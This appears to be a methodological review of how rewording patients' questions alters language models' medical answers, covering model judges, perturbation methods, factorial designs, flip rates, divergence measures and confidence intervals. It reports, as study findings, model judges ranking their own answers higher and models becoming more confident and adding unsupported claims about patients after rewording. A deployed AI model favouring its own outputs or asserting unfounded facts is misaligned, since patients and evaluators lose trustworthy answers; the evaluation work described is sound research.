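A model usually applies the standard, whoever wrote it. Researchers often measure the model's reliability with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts. Perfect agreement scores 1, and coin tosses score about 0.5 or less. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against physicians, which is about how well physicians agree with one another. On ClinConsensus, two groups of physicians scored 0.772 against each other, and GPT-5.1 averaged 0.759 against the two groups.

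Graders with similar levels of agreement can still differ in strictness. GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the ClinConsensus criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two groups of physicians. This makes it risky to compare a score GPT-5.1 gives a model with a score physicians give another physician. The ranking of models changed less: when Zheng and colleagues switched to a small judge trained on physicians' verdicts, four of the top five models stayed the same.

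Judges also favour their own model's answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers to each. To separate bias from quality, they compared how different judges ranked the same answer. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight models did this, with or without a rubric, although they were not told which model had written each answer. In HCM-Dx the judge only extracts diagnoses and matches medical terms, so there is less scope for this bias. But it misses some partial matches, which makes coverage look lower than it is.

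Adding a second judge may not expose the first one's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of judging program and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one program's confident errors. Counting each judge's vote as separate evidence can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues ran, counting votes this way produced a statistically significant difference, but a test that treated each question as one observation did not.

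A tester can check a judge before using it. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, gradually corrupted the input to GPT-5-mini and checked whether its accuracy fell, as it should if the model was using the input. Accuracy fell on all four text datasets but on only 49 of 138 tabular datasets. The study did not test medical advice, and a judge that passes can still be biased.

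Answer length is a particular problem in studies of wording. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which model judges still gave long medical answers high scores when the researchers paired those answers with unrelated questions. An anxious message may draw a longer reply than a calm one, and a judge biased toward length could score the longer reply higher even if both gave the same advice.

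## Making realistic changes to a question

A tester needs calm and frightened versions of the same message to find out whether the fear changes the AI's advice. Patients rarely write both, so the tester has to write at least one. A careless change can alter the facts or produce a sentence no patient would write. Under the elicitation criterion, changes should therefore match the ways real users' messages differ.

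### Content, format and tone

Li and colleagues sort changes into three types. Content changes affect the information in a message, format changes affect how the user structures the request, and tone changes affect emotion and point of view. A user can usually change one of these without the others, which makes it easier to trace a different answer to its cause. For the same reason, they avoided features that depend on another feature. For example, they did not vary how confidently a user states a wrong belief, because that can vary only in messages that contain one.

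They began with exam questions and changes that seemed plausible to them. Some changes proved hard to isolate or had little effect, and they used these results to decide which ones to keep. This is a sensible way to find influential features, but the resulting set can't be used to estimate how often an arbitrary change in wording matters. They then adapted the set to the patterns in HCM-Dx, their collection of 2,697 patients' messages, and had a model mark seven factors in each message.

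| Factor | Type | Present when | Edited in the rewriting experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific guess | Content | The user names a possible diagnosis or asks about one | Reworded |
| Irrelevant details | Content | The message includes information of no use for diagnosis | Yes |
| No objective data | Content | The message lacks test results or measurements such as temperature | No |
| No symptom history | Content | The message lacks details such as when the problem began or how it developed | No |
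| Unstructured question | Format | The user mixes several requests or the question is messy | Yes |
| Emotional or urgent tone | Tone | The user expresses fear, anxiety or panic | Yes |
| First person | Tone | The writer is the patient or someone close to the patient | Yes |

The first-person factor applies to 99.6% of the messages (all but about 11). Missing data and missing history are gaps in the evidence that a rewrite can't fill without inventing facts, so the group only recorded them.

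The instructions for the marking model differ slightly from these definitions. They have no label for the first person, but they separate a worried tone from "objectively urgent or severe danger". That separation is useful because danger is a fact, while worry is mostly presentation. The instructions also count a message as having a history if it includes any information about timing. The message about the tight chest would qualify because it mentions "two days", although it leaves out whether the tightness is getting worse. The labels therefore probably understate how many messages lack part of the history.

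### Four ways to make a change

The simplest method is to change the text by a fixed rule. Joshi and colleagues used a program to add typing errors, replace words with sound-alikes and delete words. The program changes only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and it does so at set levels. For deletions, these include 10%, 30% and 50% of the words. Anyone can repeat such a test exactly and see how the effect grows with the number of errors.

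However, the program has no way of identifying which words matter. One text in their experiment was a summary of research on gallbladder cancer, which the dataset labelled as a digestive disease. The model classified the text as being about a tumour, and gave the expected label only after the program corrupted words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer". The score improved because the program had damaged the evidence for a reasonable answer. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial errors do not cover the full range of what patients write, and few patients would leave out half the words in a message.

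A language model can produce more natural changes. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite patients' messages in a more colourful or more uncertain tone, and swap or remove signs of the patient's gender. They told it to add no more than one or two words of emphasis or doubt per sentence, and not to use capital letters or labels such as "URGENT".

Even so, a rewrite can change more than the tester intends. In one of their examples, a 28-year-old woman says her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. The uncertain version replaces "Should I be worried?!" with "I'm not sure if I should be worried?", which adds doubt but also makes her sound calmer. The colourful version begins "My arms really sometimes hurt", which few people would write. Their list of phrases expressing doubt also includes "a bit" and "a little", which can change the symptom itself,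 for example from chest pain to a bit of chest pain.

Li and colleagues had a similar problem when they added a sentence about worry to exam questions. In their published example, the last question also changes from "What is the most likely diagnosis?" to "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?", although no options follow. If that happened in every question, the 13.6% of answers whose correctness changed reflects both the added sentence and the reworded question.

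People can also reword messages themselves. Participants in the Oxford-led experiment in effect did this, and their messages varied in ways a programmer might not think of. But human paraphrases cost more, and people leave out facts as well as change the wording, as those participants did.

The last method is to take real messages, identify features that recur in them, and add or remove those features. Li and colleagues did this when they rewrote patients' messages in a neutral style. One message in each pair is then what a patient wrote, apart from the earlier grammar corrections, and only the other is artificial.

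Testers who invent their messages can at least compare the results with those for real messages. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned 60 low-risk health questions into 72 versions each, in English and Chinese, and tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also tested the models on 300 real posts from Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. The models that omitted the most information when answering the invented questions also tended to omit the most when answering the real posts, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.87 (1 would mean an identical order). This is encouraging, but it rests on only ten points, one for each model in each language. The comparison also covers only how the models rank. None of the real posts had a reworded version, so it can't confirm that a particular change of wording has the same effect on real messages.

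### Checking that the facts survive

Whichever method they choose, testers must check that the new version describes the same case. Chen and colleagues set rules for this in GAPS, their lung cancer benchmark. A light paraphrase may use synonyms (such as "advised" for "recommended"), everyday phrases or older medical terms, but it must keep every clinical entity, number and qualifier (a condition that limits when advice applies). A second kind of change adds plausible but irrelevant details, such as another illness, a past medicine or a laboratory result. It must not introduce a new threshold, qualifier or contraindication (a reason to avoid a treatment).

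Their software automatically rejects versions that break these rules, and every version keeps the same rubric. The model that writes the changes also receives the rubric, which should help it avoid details that would alter the right answer.

One of their examples fits the first rule poorly. It replaces a reduced eGFR, a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, with "kidneys not great". A patient might well write that, but it gives only an impression of a test result that doctors use to set the doses of some drugs. The rule on irrelevant details is also hard to apply, because another illness or medicine often affects treatment.

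Mistaking a misleading detail for an irrelevant one can greatly distort a test's results. On 17 questions about treatment decisions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 0.62 to 0.60 when Chen and colleagues added irrelevant details, and to 0.33 when they added a false medical premise instead. If a few of the supposedly irrelevant details had misled the model as the false premise did, they could have caused the entire drop from 0.62 to 0.60.

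Format changes need the same care. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which compares how models and clinicians respond to changes in gender, style and format, warns that some of its formats may hide or downplay clinical information.

Automatic checks can miss a difference that a doctor would notice, so Gourabathina and colleagues had physicians read both the original and rewritten cases. Three physicians judged each version, and none of them saw two versions of the same case. In a second analysis, the researchers kept only the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. Even in these cases, accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 13.0 for the smaller Qwen2.5-32B.

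This check is much better than none, but it is coarse. The physicians answered yes or no to three questions: whether the patient should manage at home, come in to be seen, or have a test or referral. Someone who should see a family doctor this week and someone who needs an emergency department now would both get a "yes" to coming in. The researchers point out that an unchanged recommendation does not prove that two versions are clinically equivalent. Keeping only the cases where physicians' recommendations stayed the same also guarantees that physicians look consistent, so comparing them with models on those cases is not entirely fair.

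A tester also has to compare each rewritten message with its own original. GPT-4o's accuracy was 10.1 points lower on the colourful messages than on the unchanged cases, but Gourabathina and colleagues made colourful versions of only two of their four datasets, so the unchanged cases included many exam questions with no colourful version. Part of the difference may be because the cases with colourful versions were harder. The physicians' accuracy also fell on the colourful messages, from 92.1% to 84.5% for tests and referrals.

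### One change or several at once

A tester can change one feature of a message or several together. Suppose that *y*<sub>00</sub> is the score for the original message, *y*<sub>10</sub> the score after changing feature A, *y*<sub>01</sub> the score after changing feature B, and *y*<sub>11</sub> the score after changing both. The effect of A alone is *y*<sub>10</sub> − *y*<sub>00</sub>, and the joint effect is *y*<sub>11</sub> − *y*<sub>00</sub>. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the two separate effects do not explain:

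$$\text{interaction} = y_{11} - y_{10} - y_{01} + y_{00}$$

If the interaction is zero, the combined effect is the sum of the separate effects. Measuring the interaction requires testing all four versions, which is called a factorial design.

Anyone who wants to advise patients to write differently needs to know the effect of each wording feature on its own. Testing several features together is closer to real use, because real questions combine them. For example, a patient may write in a panic, add a guess and ask three questions in one sentence.

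Testing two changes together can also hide effects that cancel out. Xu and colleagues scored how much important information each reply omitted on a scale from 1 to 5 (higher is worse). Replies to questions written in less technical and less structured language scored 0.117 points worse, while replies to questions in Chinese scored 0.145 points better than replies to those in English. The interaction was 0.004 and not statistically significant. By these estimates, the scores for a plainly worded Chinese question and a technical English one differ by about 0.02 points. A tester who compared only those two versions would conclude that neither language nor style mattered.

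Xu and colleagues write that their technical questions contain clearer contextual details as well as more medical terms. Some of the 0.117 points may therefore come from missing context in the plain-language questions rather than from their style.

Sometimes a feature means little except in combination with another. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) varies three factors: a single question or a longer conversation, a proven or an alternative treatment, and positive or negative framing. Positive framing is consistent with the medical evidence when the question is about chemotherapy, but contradicts it when the question is about an alternative remedy. Averaging the effect of positive framing would mix these two cases, so the researchers look at the combinations.

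The number of replies needed to test every combination of factors rises quickly as factors are added. Li and colleagues could edit five of their seven factors, which gives 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, versions of each message. With 2,697 messages, five models and five runs per model, a complete factorial design would need more than 2.1 million replies. They instead changed all five factors together and then changed them in groups.

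### The neutralization experiment

Neutralization means rewriting a user's message as a standard, impersonal case description meant to keep the clinical facts. Li and colleagues carried it out in four steps:

1. A model marks which factors appear in the patient's message.
2. In the same step, it rewrites the message in the third person. It corrects the grammar, removes emotion, small talk and unrelated personal details, and keeps the symptoms, their timing and location, and the medical history. It ends with one question, "What is the most likely diagnosis?"
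3. A model compares the new version with a list of facts extracted from the original message, and looks for additions and omissions.
4. Five models answer the original and the rewritten message, five times each.

The frightened user's message about the tight chest might become: "A 52-year-old patient has had chest tightness when climbing stairs for two days. It resolves after a few minutes of rest. What is the most likely diagnosis?" The rewriting model would have to either remove "I can't sleep for worrying" as an emotion or keep it as a symptom.

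The third step compares the rewritten message with the extracted list of facts instead of with the patient's original message. If the extraction missed a fact and the rewrite also dropped it, the check would not catch the omission. The paper does not report how many rewrites failed the check or what the group did with them.

The instructions also treat a patient's guess inconsistently. The rewriting model must keep it, in the form "the patient wonders if X". But the extracted list leaves out patients' questions, and the checking model must object to any diagnosis not on the list. If a patient asks "could this be lupus?", a rewrite might therefore fail the check because it keeps the guess, or pass only because it drops it.

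In all five models, the replies to the two versions differed in the same direction. Each cell shows the result for the original message, then for the rewritten one. The scores, as defined with the reference sets, are the share of listed diagnoses that were plausible, the shares of likely and of dangerous conditions that the reply mentioned, and the length of the list.

| Model | Plausibility | Coverage of likely diagnoses | Coverage of safety-critical diagnoses | Diagnoses listed |
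|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 78.1% → 87.9% | 74.3% → 50.8% | 44.3% → 25.3% | 7.48 → 3.42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.4% → 86.6% | 64.0% → 51.2% | 32.6% → 26.6% | 4.53 → 3.76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% → 84.2% | 67.9% → 54.5% | 34.0% → 28.5% | 4.62 → 3.58 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 84.1% → 86.5% | 65.5% → 50.1% | 33.3% → 26.2% | 4.63 → 3.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% → 82.9% | 65.2% → 47.0% | 27.4% → 24.9% | 4.73 → 3.55 |

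The differences are all larger than the published margins of error, but GPT-5-mini is an outlier. Its list shrank by more than half, and its coverage of dangerous conditions fell by 19 points, compared with 2.5 to 7.1 points in the other models. Its plausibility rose by almost 10 points, while theirs rose by about 2. The five models' lists also became closer in length, with 4.5 to 7.5 diagnoses for the original messages and 3.4 to 3.8 for the rewritten ones.

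Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between precision and coverage, and they do not claim that either version is better. A patient with a minor complaint might prefer a list of three plausible conditions to a list of seven. But the shorter list is worse for a patient with early signs of a heart attack if it leaves out heart attack.

They also regard the shorter lists as closer to how doctors put leading explanations first. The figures only partly support this. If a model shortened its list by dropping the weakest candidates, its coverage of the likely diagnoses should fall much less than the length of the list. That happened with GPT-5-mini, whose list shrank by 54% while its coverage fell by 32%. The other four models' lists shrank by 17–25% and their coverage fell by 20–28%. This rough comparison suggests that those models dropped strong candidates about as readily as weak ones.

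Some of the gain in plausibility may also come from the scoring, because the models that wrote the reference sets worked from similarly bare descriptions.

To find out which factors mattered, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with only some of them neutralized. Neutralizing the content factors alone had little effect. Neutralizing format or tone alone had a larger effect, and neutralizing both moved the results further toward those of the full rewrite.

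They conclude that the full effect comes from interactions among content, format and tone. However, two separate effects added together would also produce a larger joint effect, and the group does not report the calculation that would distinguish this from an interaction. The rewriting keeps the patient's guess and does not fill in missing facts, so the content change mostly removes irrelevant details. Its small effect is therefore weak evidence that patients' guesses don't matter, especially since contrary beliefs had a large effect on GPT-4.1-mini in the group's own exam test.

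### The question at the end

The rewritten messages also differ from the originals in a way that has little to do with neutral style. Every rewritten message asks for the single most likely diagnosis, and the instructions forbid asking for a list of possibilities. The original messages all ask for a diagnosis or a cause, because the group selected them for that, but in the patients' own words. A question like "what could this be?" invites several answers, while a model asked "What is the most likely diagnosis?" can reasonably give one answer and a few alternatives.

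The change in the question could explain much of the result. A shorter list tends to cover fewer conditions, and the first entries in a list are usually the most plausible, so the change alone could raise plausibility and lower coverage. It would also explain why five different models produced lists of nearly the same length.

A request can strongly affect how many diagnoses a model lists. The group's instruction to consider dangerous possibilities lengthened GPT-4.1-mini's average list by 4.66 diagnoses, more than neutralization changed any model's list. That instruction differed from the final question and went in the system prompt, so the result does not prove that the question shortened the lists. But the effect is large enough that a test should control for the question.

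The tests that neutralized only some factors could help if the tone-only version kept the patient's own question, but this is unclear because the paper prints the instructions only for the full rewriting. The format change probably did replace the question, since it is meant to turn several requests into one.

A factorial design with two factors would separate the explanations. One factor is the description, either the patient's own or the neutral one. The other is the question at the end. For GPT-5-mini, the number of diagnoses in two of the four combinations is already known:

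| | Patient's own question | "What is the most likely diagnosis?" |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's own description | 7.48 | Not tested |
| Neutral description | Not tested | 3.42 |

If the patient's description followed by the fixed question also produced about 3.4 diagnoses, the question would explain nearly all of the difference. If that combination still produced about 7.5, the question would have little effect on its own. Testing the remaining combination, a neutral description with the patient's own question, would show whether the two factors interact. In some messages the question is mixed into the description, so a tester might have to separate them by hand.

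As a control, the same model could also rewrite each message in the first person, keeping the patient's emotion, details and question. If the replies to this version also changed, part of the effect would come from the rewriting itself, for instance because the model tidies sentences or loses small details.

### Caution or confidence

Li and colleagues also measured how often replies explicitly acknowledged that the diagnosis was uncertain. A reply counted if it stated that the diagnosis was unclear or that finding it would take more information or tests, but not if it only listed possible conditions or advised seeing a doctor. The share of such replies fell from 94.6% for the original messages to 22.5% for the rewritten ones with GPT-5-mini, and from 59–68% to 14–23% with the other four models.

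At the same time, unsupported claims about the patient became more common. For example, a reply might blame the tight chest on years of smoking when the patient has not mentioned smoking. The share of diagnoses that came with such a claim rose from 24.3% to 69.8% for GPT-5-mini, and from 39–48% to 73–77% for the other models. Shorter lists do not explain the increase, because the number of such diagnoses per reply from GPT-5-mini also rose, from about 1.8 before the rewriting to 2.4 after it (the share multiplied by the average list length).

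The figures fit poorly with the paper's interpretation of these two changes as "more cautious and abstracted model behavior". A reply with less stated uncertainty and more assumptions about the patient is normally less cautious, even if it lists fewer diagnoses. The rewritten messages were supposed to keep all the medical evidence in the originals, so nothing in the facts justified the extra confidence.

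Part of the change may have a harmless explanation. A third-person case that ends by asking for the most likely diagnosis looks like an exam question, and an exam answer does not usually warn that the patient needs tests. Writing style may also affect the measure of unsupported claims. The doctors on the consultation website scored 71.3% on it, perhaps because they wrote briefly and stated conclusions without explaining them. A model made both judgements, and the clinicians who reviewed the group's reference sets and matching did not check those judgements.

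Testing the same four combinations of description and question would help here. If replies to the neutral description acknowledged uncertainty again when the patient's own question followed it, the fixed question had suppressed the warnings. If they did not, the neutral description was probably responsible. To determine whether the models had become more cautious or only more concise, clinicians could mark every unsupported claim and judge whether each reply's confidence matched the facts in the message, without knowing which version had produced the reply.

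## Measuring how much the answer moves

After rewording a question without changing its facts, a tester needs a measure of how much the answers differ. The choice of measure matters because a change of wording can alter many individual answers while the model's overall accuracy stays almost the same. This happened in a pilot study that Li and colleagues ran on exam questions before studying patients' messages.

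The researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini 949 questions from MedQA and 921 from the harder MedXpertQA, with the answer options hidden. The model answered 59.9% of the MedQA questions and 19.3% of the MedXpertQA questions correctly. The researchers then changed one feature at a time, for example by rewriting the case as if the patient were telling it, and had a model judge mark the new answers. They ran each version of each question five times at a temperature of 0.7.

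The paper gives two accounts of how the group chose the MedQA questions. The main text says a model judge kept the questions about diagnosis. The appendix gives a rule that keeps emergency-department questions by searching for keywords such as "triage", "on arrival" and "brought to". These methods would select different questions, and emergency questions may differ from diagnosis questions in how sensitive they are to wording. The paper's example of the man who has felt tired for three months contains none of the keywords, so the keyword rule probably did not produce the final set, but it is still unclear which questions the results describe.

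### Right and wrong, before and after

The pilot has a paired design. The model answers both versions of every question, so differences in difficulty between questions don't get mixed up with the effect of wording.

Each pair of answers falls into one of four groups. For the switch to the first person on MedQA, the shares are:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 52.1% | 7.8% | 59.9% |
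| Wrong before | 7.5% | 32.6% | 40.1% |
| Total | 59.6% | 40.4% | 100% |

If *b* is the share that went from right to wrong and *c* is the share that went from wrong to right, then

$$\text{flip rate} = b + c \qquad\qquad \text{change in accuracy} = c - b$$

Li and colleagues report a flip rate of 15.2%, and the four shares follow from that figure and the two accuracies. (Rounding makes the changed groups add up to 15.3%.) The model lost about as many correct answers as it gained, so its accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points. The same arithmetic gives the approximate direction of the flips for every change they tried on MedQA:

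| Change | Flip rate | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 15.2% | 8% | 7% | 59.6% |
| Sentence about worry | 13.6% | 7% | 6% | 58.7% |
| Misleading belief | 31.6% | 21% | 10% | 49.2% |
| Test results removed | 14.6% | 12% | 3% | 51.3% |
| Symptom history removed | 27.3% | 25% | 3% | 38.0% |
| User asks the model to agree with a given answer | 22.3% | 3% | 19% | 76.4% |
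| Answer options shown | 28.3% | 3% | 25% | 82.1% |

Switching to the first person and removing the test results had about the same flip rate, but the balance between better and worse answers was very different. Without the test results, nearly four times as many answers got worse as got better, as expected when evidence is missing. A high flip rate is not always bad. Showing the options produced one of the highest, but almost all of those flips were improvements because the right answer was now on the page.

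On MedXpertQA, switching to the first person flipped more answers than removing the test results did (13.1% compared with 9.6%), although it lowered accuracy by less (0.5 points compared with 2.9). Flips count only changes between right and wrong, so they miss cases where a model replaces one wrong diagnosis with another and the patient gets different advice. This matters on MedXpertQA, where about four in five answers were wrong to begin with. A tester who wants to know how often the advice changes should also count changes in the answer itself.

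### Spread and distance

A tester with several wordings can also report the spread between the best and the worst. If *A<sub>w</sub>* is the accuracy with wording *w*,

$$\text{spread} = \max_w A_w - \min_w A_w$$

The benchmark *Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, October 2026) applies this measure to models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. One task is to give a customer's support ticket a priority from 0 to 4 by following a stated rule. The researchers worded the rule in six ways, none meant to mislead. The best model, a commercial one called Jev, had a median accuracy of 87.4%, but its accuracy ranged from 70.8% to 94.6% depending on the wording.

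A spread means little without the number of wordings behind it, because adding a wording can widen the spread but never narrow it.

None of these measures registers a change in confidence that leaves the top answer in place. Suppose a rewording lowers the probability of "yes" to "Should I see a doctor today?" from 95% to 85%. The most likely answer is still "yes", but three times as many patients would hear "no" (15% instead of 5%). To capture such shifts, Sharma and colleagues compare whole distributions of answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For distributions *P* and *Q* with average *M*, it is

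$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, calculated with base-2 logarithms, is 0 when the two distributions of answers are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. When there are two possible answers and one falls from 95% to 85% of responses, the divergence is 0.021. A fall from 55% to 45% gives only 0.007, although it changes the most common answer.

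The ticket results contain the same contrast. Kev is a family of open models, here in its largest and smallest sizes:

| Model | Median accuracy | Range over wordings | Flip rate of the top answer | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 87.4% | 70.8–94.6% | 20.9% | 0.105 |
| Kev-9B | 56.5% | 47.6–66.0% | 34.2% | 0.048 |
| Kev-0.8B | 28.2% | 23.6–35.8% | 35.3% | 0.007 |

The smallest model changed its top answer most often, but its probabilities hardly moved, which suggests that most of the changes were between nearly tied answers. Jev changed its top answer less often, but its probabilities moved about 15 times as far. A chatbot that writes paragraphs has no short list of permitted answers, so a tester has to estimate its probabilities by running the same question many times and counting how often each answer appears.

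### Answers that change without rewording

The rerun baseline measures the effect of random sampling alone. It is the flip rate when the tester submits the identical input again. If the model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly, two runs disagree about correctness with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

This is 0 for a question that the model always gets right, 18% when *p* is 0.9, and 50% when *p* is 0.5.

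Li and colleagues do not report a rerun baseline in the main text or the appendices, so the 15.2% for the first person is hard to interpret. If GPT-4.1-mini chose between two answers with equal probability on 30% of the questions and never varied on the rest, rerunning the unchanged questions would flip 15% of the answers. The group describes the effects of tone as smaller than the others but still meaningful. The published figures don't establish that the first-person effect is meaningful.

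The group could calculate the baseline without any new model runs, because it already has five runs of each original question. If *k* of *m* runs are correct, the share of pairs of runs that disagree is

$$\frac{2k(m-k)}{m(m-1)}$$

For four correct answers out of five, this is 40%. The rerun baseline is the average over all questions, and it also includes any inconsistency in the model judge's marking.

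Subtracting the baseline from the flip rate is useful, but the result is easy to misread. Let *p* and *q* be the chances of a correct answer to the original and the reworded question. One run of each will disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average rerun baseline of the two versions leaves

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

Suppose a rewording lowers the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 70%. The flip rate is 34% and the average rerun baseline is 30%. Subtracting the baseline leaves only 4 points, although the model has become 20 points less likely to give the patient a correct answer.

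A more direct measure is the average absolute difference between *p* and *q* over all questions. It is at least as large as the change in accuracy and, if the runs are independent, no larger than the flip rate. For first-person wording on MedQA, it therefore lies between 0.3 and 15.2 points, so the effect could be trivial or substantial. For misleading beliefs, it lies between 10.7 and 31.6 points.

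### Stable accuracy with unstable answers

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, estimated this average directly. They took questions from four general benchmarks and put about 21,000 characters of made-up words in front of them, which should not change the answers. They ran each question 20 times without the added text and twice with each of ten such texts, all at a temperature of 1.0.

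If Δ<sub>i</sub> is the change in the share of correct answers to question *i*, and there are *N* questions, their measure of instability is

$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

They also report the average drop among the tenth of questions that suffered most.

With only 20 runs per condition, both measures come out above zero even if the text has no effect. To estimate this noise floor, the researchers drew simulated "before" and "after" groups from the runs without added text, repeated this 1,000 times, and calculated the same measures. They then subtracted the average from the observed values. These are the results on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, in percentage points:

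| Model | Change in accuracy | Observed instability | Noise floor | Corrected instability | Corrected drop in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 15.9 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy did not change, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. On the worst tenth of questions, its chance of a correct answer fell by about 20 percentage points. The correction matters because almost half of GPT-5.5's observed instability in the table was noise. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder benchmark, noise made up two-thirds of it.

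Picking out the worst questions adds a further bias, because some of them look bad only by chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used half of the runs to choose the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure the drop. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, this reduced the measured drop from 36.8 to 29.0 points. A tester who collects a chatbot's most alarming failures should rerun them before reporting how bad they are.

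The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes was 0.00 on average. Noise alone cannot explain this, because two halves of the same model's runs had an average correlation of 0.73. Knowing which questions one model is fragile on is therefore little help in predicting where another will fail.

The experiment is strong evidence that a steady average can hide real changes, but it did not test ordinary variation in wording. Patients don't begin their questions with pages of nonsense, although as few as ten tokens of it had some effect on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and random web pages also had some effect on GPT-5.4. The models in the table also ran without a reasoning step. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to work through the problem first, its corrected instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points.

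### Testing whether a change exceeds chance

To find out whether a change of wording makes a model more or less accurate, a tester can use McNemar's test, which Kostić and colleagues applied to their synonyms and rearranged sentences. If *B* and *C* are the numbers of questions that changed in each direction, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(B-C)^2}{B+C}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In an average run of the pilot, the switch to the first person turned about 74 MedQA answers from right to wrong and 71 from wrong to right, which gives a value of 0.06. The misleading beliefs turned about 201 answers from right to wrong and 99 from wrong to right, which gives about 35.

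However, random reruns also produce balanced flips. McNemar's test therefore cannot distinguish a wording that has no effect from one that helps on some questions and hurts on just as many others. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a test that can detect such effects one question at a time:

1. Run the original and the reworded question *k* times each.
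2. Convert every reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Calculate how similar the original replies are to one another, and how similar they are to the replies to the reworded question.
3. Measure the distance between these two sets of similarities, for example with the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
4. Pool all 2*k* replies, deal them at random into two new groups, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times.

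If the wording has no effect, it makes no difference which replies carry the label "reworded", so the real distance should look like the shuffled ones. If *R* of *N* shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the *p*-value is

$$\frac{1+R}{1+N}$$

The number of runs limits what the test can detect. With three replies to each version, there are only 20 ways to split the six replies into two groups of three, so even the clearest difference has a *p*-value of about 5%. With five replies to each, there are 252 ways, and the lowest possible *p*-value is about 0.4%.

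A significant result means the replies differ in content more than expected by chance, but it doesn't show which replies are better. The similarity measure can also miss differences that matter to a patient. Two long replies may score as almost identical even if one advises a visit today and the other a visit next week. For decision support, a tester could run the same shuffling test on the recommended action instead of the full text.

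Even when a rewording passes this test, we may not know which of its features caused the difference. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 MedQA cases, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Without the paraphrase result, the 14.9% would have looked like evidence that the model was sensitive to gender.

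For claims about one feature, Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the edit under study with paraphrases that change about as many tokens. The pilot's first-person version needs this control because it changes vocabulary as well as point of view. In the published example, "hyperlipidemia" becomes "high cholesterol" and "leukocyte count" becomes "white blood cell count". A third-person paraphrase with similar substitutions would help separate the effect of the first person from that of the vocabulary.

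They also compared the measures, including mutual information, a consistency measure from an earlier study of MedPerturb. Distances between each question's answer distributions detected effects much more reliably than flip rates did.

### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

Li and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the results, with replacement, and recording how much the average varies. They treated every run of every question as a separate observation, so MedQA's 949 questions, each run five times, gave 4,745 observations. Their interval for accuracy on first-person questions, 59.6% ± 1.4 points, is what 4,745 independent observations would produce.

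But five runs of the same question are not independent. If the model always gets a question right, the second run adds nothing to the first. The margin of error should be roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}/5}{949}}$$

Here *V*<sub>between</sub> is the variance of *p* from question to question, and *V*<sub>within</sub> is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the variance from run to run. If all five runs always agreed, the margin would be 3.1 points. If the rerun baseline were 15%, *V*<sub>within</sub> would be 0.075 and *V*<sub>between</sub> about 0.166, giving a margin of 2.7 points, almost twice the published one. Extra runs would barely narrow this margin because they reduce only the *V*<sub>within</sub> term, so a more precise average requires more questions.

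The remedy is to resample whole questions. The tester draws 949 questions at random with replacement, keeps all the runs of both versions for each one, and recalculates the flip rate and the change in accuracy. She repeats this at least a thousand times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Zhang and colleagues used this method. It also preserves the pairing between the two versions of each question, which would be lost if she compared a separate interval for each version.

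The pilot also reports an accuracy of 18.8% ± 0.2 points for the sentence about worry on MedXpertQA, but even 4,605 independent observations would give a margin of about 1.1 points. The published interval is either a misprint or was calculated by some other method.

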